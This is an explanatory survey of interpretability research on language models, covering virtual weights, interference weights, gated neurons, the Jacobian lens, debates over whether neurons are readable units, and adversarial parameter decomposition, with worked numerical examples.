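Weights can also help predict what heads do in larger models, though with less certainty. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) defines a statistic that is low when a head's attention depends little on position. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower values tended to behave more like induction heads on repeated random sequences (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had values in the lowest 7% to 30%. Many other heads also had low values,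 so the statistic narrows the search but cannot identify an induction head by itself. *Talking Heads* (2024) split heads' weight matrices into simpler components and used these to predict some known interactions between heads in different layers.

### Where multiplying matrices stops working

The attention shares in the expansion are unknown until we run a forward pass on a particular prompt. If we record the shares and hold them fixed, an attention-only model becomes linear, apart from normalisation. MLPs remain nonlinear even then. We can multiply out the weights that lead into a neuron (W₁E) and, in a one-layer model, those that lead from it to the logits (UW₂), but we cannot combine the two into a single table. For example, a token that adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input raises its output by 1 if the other inputs sum to 3, but has no effect if they sum to −3. MLPs hold about two thirds of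 the parameters in a standard transformer, and Elhage and colleagues made little progress with them.

Normalisation is a smaller obstacle, although its scale factor makes it hard to compare contributions that pass through different normalisation steps. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed this problem from GPT-2 models, including the largest, by switching off their normalisation layers one at a time during fine-tuning. The resulting models' weight matrices are easier to multiply together, but they differ from the original models' weights.

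### Projecting every weight into the vocabulary

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) tried to read all of a full-sized transformer's weights in this way, including its MLPs. They multiplied every layer's weights by the embedding matrix to get a list of top-scoring tokens for each neuron's input and output weights, and a list of top-scoring token pairs for each attention head. This method assumes that directions in the residual stream keep roughly the same meaning in every layer as they have at the embedding, and it ignores normalisation and biases.

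Many of the lists made sense. In GPT-2 medium, some attention heads paired tokens by gender, geography or part of speech, and some neurons had lists about months, media or bodily organs. But Dar and colleagues chose the heads by hand from the model's 384, and took the neurons from the roughly 5% whose input and output lists overlapped by at least 15%. The examples show that some weights are readable, but not how common such weights are or whether the model uses them as the lists suggest.

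Their other tests were less selective. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and found that the top tokens of the most active weights overlapped more with the top tokens of the layer's output than with those of a random vector. Projection also let them match the layers of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights, though the layers looked unrelated without it. In the most demanding test, they fine-tuned the last three layers of one GPT-2 model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used the embedding matrices to translate a second GPT-2 model's activations for those layers. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy when the activations came from the second model's top layers, and the other eight did no better than chance.

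Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested the output-value tables more systematically. They took 20 relations, such as country to capital, and examined every head in six models, up to Llama-3.1 70B. For each relation, they counted how often a head's table, given the first token of a pair, ranked the correct second token among the top few. A head counted as implementing the relation if it succeeded for at least 15% of pairs. They then ran the models to compare these scores with the heads' actual outputs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. In one ablation experiment, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at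 95%.

These results are good evidence that the tables describe what many heads write, even in large models. They do not show when a head will attend to a country, and a search for 20 chosen relations can miss whatever else a head does.

### Why models contain large weights that do not help

Even where the algebra is exact, a large weight may have no useful function. The likely cause is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In two dimensions, at most two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. A calculation that reads one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present.

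Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain what this does to weights. Their simplest model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of WᵀW is the virtual weight from one feature to one output. Since the goal is to return x unchanged, the ideal virtual weight is 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to every other output.

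Suppose there are three features, two dimensions and no bias. The best arrangement spreads the features evenly, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the output is correct. If the first two features are present, each with value 1, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model restores only half of each value. When features rarely occur together, this error adds less to the loss than leaving one feature out would.

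The six weights of −0.5 are interference weights, which arise from fitting three features into two dimensions. A model that could set all nine entries separately would make them zero. Interference can also be positive. Five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, in which each feature has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 prevents false activations but reduces the correct output from 1 to 0.69.

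Size does not always distinguish interference weights from useful ones. Olah and colleagues built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated target than copying, in which the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. They instead classified each weight by removing it and measuring the change in the model's loss, its average error on the data. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a later method of ranking the weights in a toy model of this kind. Keeping only the best-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the removed weights had been increasing the loss.

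### Decomposing a one-layer language model

Unlike toy models, language models have no known target. In 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a 4,096-token vocabulary and a 1,024-token context. They left out normalisation and biases so that the matrix products would be exact.

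The model has about 2.9 million parameters. It trained on a single pass through 98 million tokens of English and code from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection. Its loss on new text was 3.38 nats per token, equivalent to a perplexity of about 29, and was still falling when training stopped. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are suitable units, and Turner and colleagues replaced them with features from a transcoder, a second network they trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has 4,096 features, of which only a few should be active at once. They added its error back to the logits separately, so the decomposed model gives the same outputs as the original.

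They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Attention scores between tokens or positions | 104.9 |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 |

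The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count. The virtual weights cannot vary independently. For example, the direct table to the logits has 21 million entries but a rank of at most 256, so changing one entry also changes others.

The largest direct weight from "IN" is plainly a mistake. It raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only worsen predictions on that data. The model still correctly predicts "E" after "IN" when completing "ACETYLCHOLINE", because the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP all give "E" a fairly high score, although each ranks a different wrong token first.

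### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where p_j is the model's probability for token j and the average runs over positions in the text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight.

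A large weight can have very low effectiveness. Take two sources that are each active at 1% of positions, with s = 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.01 × 0.16, or 0.0008. A weight of 1.5 to a token with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of about 0.0000001, roughly 7,000 times less. The other paths have already made the second token so unlikely that raising its logit hardly matters.

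Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one removes the weight, so it is positive for useful weights and negative for harmful ones. For the same type of weight, it equals

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · y_j]

where y_j is 1 if token j actually comes next and 0 otherwise. Suppose that w = 1, s = 1 and p_j = 0.2 whenever the source is active. Removing the weight then raises the loss by 0.865 nats each time token j comes next, and lowers it by 0.135 nats each time another token does. The weight is helpful if j comes next in more than 13.5% of these cases, and harmful if it does so less often. Two data sets could therefore give the same weight opposite signs, even if the model's probabilities were identical on both.

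Weights that lead to features or attention scores need longer calculations, because their effects pass through the activation function or the softmax. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation, so they measured it for selected weights over the whole training set and for random samples of weights over a billion tokens. They needed this much text because a typical weight helps at some positions and hurts at others, so its average helpfulness is small and hard to distinguish from zero.

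### What the measurements found

Sorting the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list, with a score about 1,000 times lower than those of the most effective weights. "T" ranked first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals.

The largest weights were sometimes helpful. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights helped by promoting fragments of Chinese characters. Another responded to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promoted tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic-script weights down the list, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

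The effects of weights on different paths can also cancel. One feature was active mainly on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. Turner and colleagues ran the model on 271 passages and found that these positions had an almost equal and opposite effect through the attention heads, so the direct weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature tracked position. Attention to earlier code activated the feature, and the most effective direct weights, which were negative ones from whitespace tokens other than line breaks, kept it off on those tokens.

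Across the model, the weights with the highest effectiveness were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each type scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, and the weights below that made almost no difference. Turner and colleagues also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

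| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level.

The 15% of weights that remain in the last row still number about 50 million, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, close to the original model's size, performance suffered badly. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, which suggests that a better ranking would not solve the problem. However, an estimated 2.4% of all weights provided 90% of the benefit, and 13.6% provided 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

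Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model could be described with far fewer weights using better ones. Some of the transcoder's features mixed unrelated things, and the four heads probably did too. Other researchers look for better units by splitting the weights into components, or train models in which most weights are zero. The measurements also do not scale well to larger models, and GPT-3 has about 60,000 times as many parameters as this model.

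### Why the input distribution was necessary

The weights alone were enough to calculate that "IN" raises the logit of "utions" for every prompt. Classifying that weight as interference also required running the model on text to find the probability it assigns to "utions" when "IN" appears, and checking the text to see how often "utions" actually comes next.

The classification therefore applies only to text like that used in the measurements. A weight that other paths normally cancel could affect the output on an unusual prompt where those paths are weaker. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that research on a model's goals can mostly ignore these weights, but are not yet fully convinced.

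## Following a recalled fact through a running model

Multiplying out every connection was feasible for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, has about 2,800 times as many, spread over 32 layers. To find out how such a model recalls a fact, researchers usually give it a prompt that calls for the fact and check which parts of the network contribute to the answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, did this with single neurons as the units.

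One of their examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 (L28 n2760). It adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, though the two subjects have little in common except the name.

A list of what activates the neuron can miss this. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to describe when neurons activate, and used it to label every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The labels scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics, but the label for L28 n2760 does not mention John.

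### How a gated neuron works

Llama's MLPs differ from the simpler kind described earlier because each neuron has a gate, a design that engineers call SwiGLU. A neuron has three vectors of fixed weights: a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and an output vector w. If x is the normalised residual-stream vector at one position, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

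and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g · x determines whether the gate is open. The sign of the activation then depends on u · x:

| g · x | u · x | Activation | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | Open |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | Open |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | Closed |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | Closed |

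Shone and Dunlap found that the gate of L28 n2760 opens only when the neuron's activation is negative, so whenever the neuron has a strong effect, it adds a multiple of −w, where w is its output vector. Someone who read w from the weights and looked up which tokens it promotes would get the sign of that effect wrong.

The weights alone almost never determine the sign of the activation. Unless u and g lie on the same line, the activation can be positive or negative when the gate is open, depending on the input. The earlier layers may never produce inputs that give one of these signs, but finding that out usually requires running the model.

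But whatever the input, the neuron can only add some multiple of w. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore compares a neuron to a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Unlike with a steering vector, the context determines when the model adds the neuron's vector and how much of it.

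In a few cases, the weights also help to predict when a neuron will fire. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that some first-layer heads in GPT-2 small approximately compute a linear summary of the surrounding text. This makes it possible to use the weights and a single "calibration text" to work out what some first-layer neurons respond to, even if they never fired on that text. One such neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Predicting when a neuron in layer 28 will fire is much harder, because its input depends on the attention and MLP computations in the 28 layers before it.

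### Translating a neuron's output into words

Dar and colleagues interpreted such vectors by multiplying them by the unembedding matrix. Doing this with w or −w treats the vector as if it went straight to the output, although later layers may transform it first. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the average effect of the later layers and includes it in the calculation. Anthropic researchers introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

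The researchers build the lens for layer ℓ as follows:

1. They run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its training text.
2. For each prompt, they calculate how much a tiny change to each entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change each entry of the final-layer vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
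3. They average the matrices over positions and prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying a vector v by J_ℓ, normalising the result and multiplying by the unembedding matrix U gives each token a score. The tokens with the highest scores are used to interpret v. Because the average includes later positions, a high score means v tends to make the model write that token at some point, not necessarily next.

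For example, in two dimensions, suppose the unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0), the row for "John" is (0, 1), and a neuron adds (1, 0). Multiplying that vector directly by U gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. If the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "Paris" 0.2 and "John" 0.9 before normalisation.

Averaging separates what a vector usually leads the model to write from what it does in one context, so the result can be wrong for a particular prompt. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, its lists for roughly the first third of the layers were mostly uninterpretable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their preliminary "J++" version fits separate matrices to different clusters of activations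 and mostly discards the clusters that give poor lists.

The J-lens combines two of the three kinds of evidence. Building it requires running the model, but afterwards it can translate any neuron's output weights into a label by multiplication alone. The label therefore depends on both the neuron's weights and a statistic from the 1,000 prompts used to build the lens.

### What neurons add, and where

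Shone and Dunlap first asked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neuron L28 n2760 responds to two unrelated subjects but adds the same thing for both, so only its input is mixed.

The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons. A neuron that adds one concept through w and an unrelated one through −w would not add both at once. The finding depends on a judgement about which concepts are related, and on a method that describes vectors using single tokens.

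Shone and Dunlap then tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change as they pass through the network, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They moved neurons' output vectors, unchanged, to other layers' positions in the residual stream. If later layers use a vector the same way wherever it enters, its effect on the answer should be similar. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

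This is compatible with the reason for having a J-lens. The same vector could represent "John" at both layer 12 and layer 18, even if only the last layers turn it into a high logit for that token. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix too early skips that step.

### Why removing one neuron rarely removes a fact

Shone and Dunlap also changed the neurons that contribute to a fact until the model got it wrong. This usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that the model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths.

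A fact would be hard to remove if several paths contributed to its recall. Suppose "John" leads the next-best token by 3 logits, and five neurons each contribute 0.8 to that lead. Switching off any one of them leaves a lead of 2.2, so greedy decoding gives the same answer. Switching off four turns the lead into −0.2, and the model answers incorrectly. A researcher who tested one neuron at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that none of the five mattered, but measuring the logits would reveal each contribution.

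The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. With 100 candidate neurons, there are about 3.9 million groups of four, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to try. A label such as "adds John" helps them choose.

An earlier attempt to explain recall through neurons was less successful. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from an athlete's name to a sport, but could not work out how its neurons look up the memorised fact. Shone and Dunlap's result does not solve that problem, because it leaves open how the earlier layers turn a description of a password cracker into an input that activates L28 n2760, the neuron that adds "John".

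### Whether neurons are readable units

By 2023, interpretability researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons. In one image model, a neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. A project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned instead to transcoders and similar networks that re-express activations as learned features.

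Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. The later layers of the image model were hard to read, he wrote, because its architecture had faults and the tools were weak. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

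Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

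Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. The older figures came from different models and scoring methods, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much cleaner networks have become.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally at Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. They named three results that would have counted against neurons:

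- **No identifiable role for single neurons.** The meaningful units would then be groups of neurons or directions across them.
- **Strong activations on many unrelated inputs** that no short description could cover.
- **Descriptions too vague to predict** when a neuron fires and how strongly.

They found none of these in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in its experts to zero at each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, so this does not mean 92.2% of neurons are useless. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the rest.

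To test the descriptions, another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart from passages about a neuron's subject. Simulating a neuron's strong activations token by token was harder. When a neuron was switched off, substituting values simulated from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage.

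Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *NeuronScope* (2026) characterises a neuron by the texts that activate it most, and splits those texts into groups if they have several meanings. By that standard, a neuron that responds to password crackers and Gospels is mixed. Shone and Dunlap instead look at what a neuron adds, and by that standard the same neuron has one meaning.

Results from other networks are less favourable for single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image model, directions across many neurons gave fuller and clearer explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata's point about faulty architectures might also apply to AlexNet, but Cammarata describes improvements to a different image model.

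The number of neurons is also a problem. In a study of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each model must keep per token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
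|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The study also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

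These figures show that an explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear label. To test the 90% figure directly, other researchers would need to label a random sample of neurons, including their weaker activations, and inneratom-ai plans such a study.

### What probes and ablations can show about a fact

A probe that predicts from the activations at layer 20 whether the answer to a question is "John" would show that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it. A list of words from the J-lens has the same weakness. In an experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list just before Claude answered "soccer". The activations used to produce the list could have caused the answer, or merely reflected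 a choice the model had made elsewhere.

To test whether the "Soccer" vector affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with an equally strong "Rugby" vector and left the rest of the activations unchanged. Claude then answered "rugby", so the activations did affect the answer. In another test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the "spider" vector with an "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

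Such an intervention shows only that a part matters for the task tested. When the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the vector for "Spanish" in its activations with the one for "French", it named the language as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who tried only the first two tasks might have concluded that everything the model does with the language depends on that vector.

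Ablation has a similar limit. If switching off a group of neurons makes the model get a question wrong, those neurons matter for that prompt, but the fact may survive elsewhere and reappear when the question is asked differently. Shone and Dunlap found something like this when they tested methods of "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

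Testing a neuron on randomly chosen prompts can limit how often it might behave unexpectedly, but only for prompts from the same distribution. If it does nothing unexpected on 1,000 prompts, one can be 95% confident that it behaves unexpectedly on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts from that distribution, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a service that handles a billion such prompts a day, this still allows up to about three million exceptions daily.

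testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to the work at Goodfire and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, glitch tokens, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Tigges and colleagues did go beyond ordinary text in one respect. From the descriptions of neurons, their system wrote passages that activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. But a search that starts from a neuron's description is unlikely to find a trigger that the description omits.

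## Splitting a small language model's weights into working parts

Engineers choose a model's neurons and attention heads before training, but the computations the model learns need not match those units. One computation may use parts of several heads, or a direction that runs across many neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses training to find the parts. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any one token. Goodfire published the method in May 2026, along with a test on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer that the researchers had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. VPD builds on two methods from 2025, APD and SPD, which introduced most of the core ideas but dealt mainly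 with toy models.

### Why split weights instead of activations

Most earlier searches for better units started from activations. A transcoder's features, for example, are often readable, but the transcoder is a different network from the MLP it imitates and may reach similar outputs by a different calculation. Larger transcoders also tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature for every passage in its training text, which would amount to a table of memorised answers. An engineer who knows which features are active still doesn't know which weights to edit to change a behaviour.

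Pieces of weights stay within the original architecture, because any combination of them is a set of weights the model could have had. They also work for attention layers, where researchers have found activation-based methods hard to apply. But researchers still disagree about whether neurons are poor units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as features learned from activations.

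### How VPD finds the pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming vector with v_c, multiplies u_c by the result, and adds this to the output, so it responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. For example, the method can split a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) into one piece that turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and another that turns (0, 1) into (0, 3). When the input is (1, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so removing all or part of it doesn't change the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition.

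Many other sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. VPD looks for one in which most pieces are unnecessary most of the time. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France. On prompts unrelated to this fact, removing the weights that encode it should do no harm.

A second network estimates the causal importance g of every piece at each token position, where g is 1 if the piece must be kept and 0 if it can be removed. This network is a transformer that takes as input the activations entering all the matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has.

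Training then weakens the pieces and compares the output with the original model's. Each piece keeps a share of its strength equal to

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r lies between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from none to full. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a piece keeps 60%. The remainder always has g = 0, so the model should work without it.

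Removing all the unneeded pieces together would be too weak a test. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unneeded, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. VPD therefore requires that the output stay the same for every combination of r. It can't test them all, so it draws some values of r at random and uses an optimiser, the adversary, to search for values that change the output as much as possible. Without the adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues got decompositions that looked sound under random removal but gave worse-than-random predictions under the worst combinations.

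If the adversary could choose its settings separately for each text, even good decompositions would fail. Suppose 100 inactive pieces each add 0.1 or −0.1 to a logit at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, but removing all the negative ones would leave about 5. To keep the adversary from exploiting such noise, the researchers make it carry its settings over from one batch of text to the next in training, and use the same settings for every text in a batch in tests.

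### Four aims and five loss terms

The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms, which serve four aims:

| Aim | Loss term | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original weights | Average squared entry of the remainder | 10,000,000 |
| Each token needs few pieces | Sum of gᵖ over all pieces | 0.0002 |
| Removing any unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged | KL divergence from the original output under random removal | 0.5 |
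| (same aim) | KL divergence under adversarial removal | 0.5 |
| Each piece is simple | Extra penalty on pieces that many tokens need | 0.0001 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the second term closer to a plain count of the needed pieces.

The last term is there because even a rank-one piece can combine two unrelated jobs. If n tokens in a batch need a piece, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). For a piece that does two jobs, each for 100 different tokens, this expression equals 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. For two separate pieces, the total is 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332, so training favours the split. The researchers still found some pieces with two unrelated roles, and they are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

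### How well the pieces reproduce the model

VPD split all 24 of the model's weight matrices other than the embedding and unembedding. It started with 38,912 pieces and had about 10,000 in use at the end. On average, a token needed 205 of the pieces in use, or 2.1%.

The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The pieces without the remainder had a loss of 2.72, which rose to 2.84 under random removal. Keeping only the pieces that the second network rated above zero gave 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Adversarial removal did far more damage, especially when the adversary had longer to search:

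| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that token a probability of 44%. At a divergence of 25, almost nothing of the original predictions remains. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore affect the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues think higher robustness is possible, but they do not know how much is enough, because a strong adversary can also exploit harmless noise.

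The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active units, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output. VPD's advantage disappeared when the transcoders also trained on the final output. One set raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD, when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training. But when transcoders trained this way received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly with the original ones. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. The transcoders had apparently adapted to the kind of activations they received in training, whereas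 VPD's pieces depended much less on what the rest of the network was doing.

Separate runs of VPD produce different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the directions that pieces read or write, and 0.28 for whole pieces. Standard per-layer transcoders scored 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the pieces from any one run are only one of many workable ways to divide up the model.

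### Attention spread over several heads

The model stores the query matrices of its six heads as one large matrix, and likewise the key matrices, so a single piece can extend over all the heads. Multiplying out the pieces gives each head's query-key matrix as a sum over pairs:

W_QK = Σ_c Σ_k v_c (u_c · u_k) v_kᵀ

Here c runs over the query pieces, k runs over the key pieces, and u_c and u_k are the parts of their write directions that belong to that head. Each query-key pair contributes separately to the attention score. Because the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, the contribution also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

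In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are each necessary for more than 96% of tokens. In several heads, they raise attention to nearby tokens and either barely change or lower attention to distant ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing query pieces one at a time, removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. Earlier studies usually attributed this behaviour to a single "previous-token head".

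The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The researchers calculated the strength of such interactions almost entirely from the weights. The only statistic they took from text was the usual sign of each piece's activation, which they needed to tell whether a pair raises or lowers attention.

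### From "princess" to "her"

An attribution graph traces how pieces influence one another on a particular prompt. Each node is a piece at one token position. The strength of a link is the earlier piece's activation multiplied by how much a small change in it would directly change the later piece. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%, and the graph has two main paths to this prediction:

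1. **From "princess".** A piece in the first layer's MLP reads the embedding of "princess" and feeds another piece, which is active for female names and words about women, among other things. In the last layer, attention carries this information from "princess" to "lost", and an output piece there raises the logit of "her". Removing that output piece from the full model makes "his" the top prediction.
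2. **From "lost".** Other pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to the verb. They feed pieces in the third layer's MLP that raise the logits of pronouns likely to follow it.

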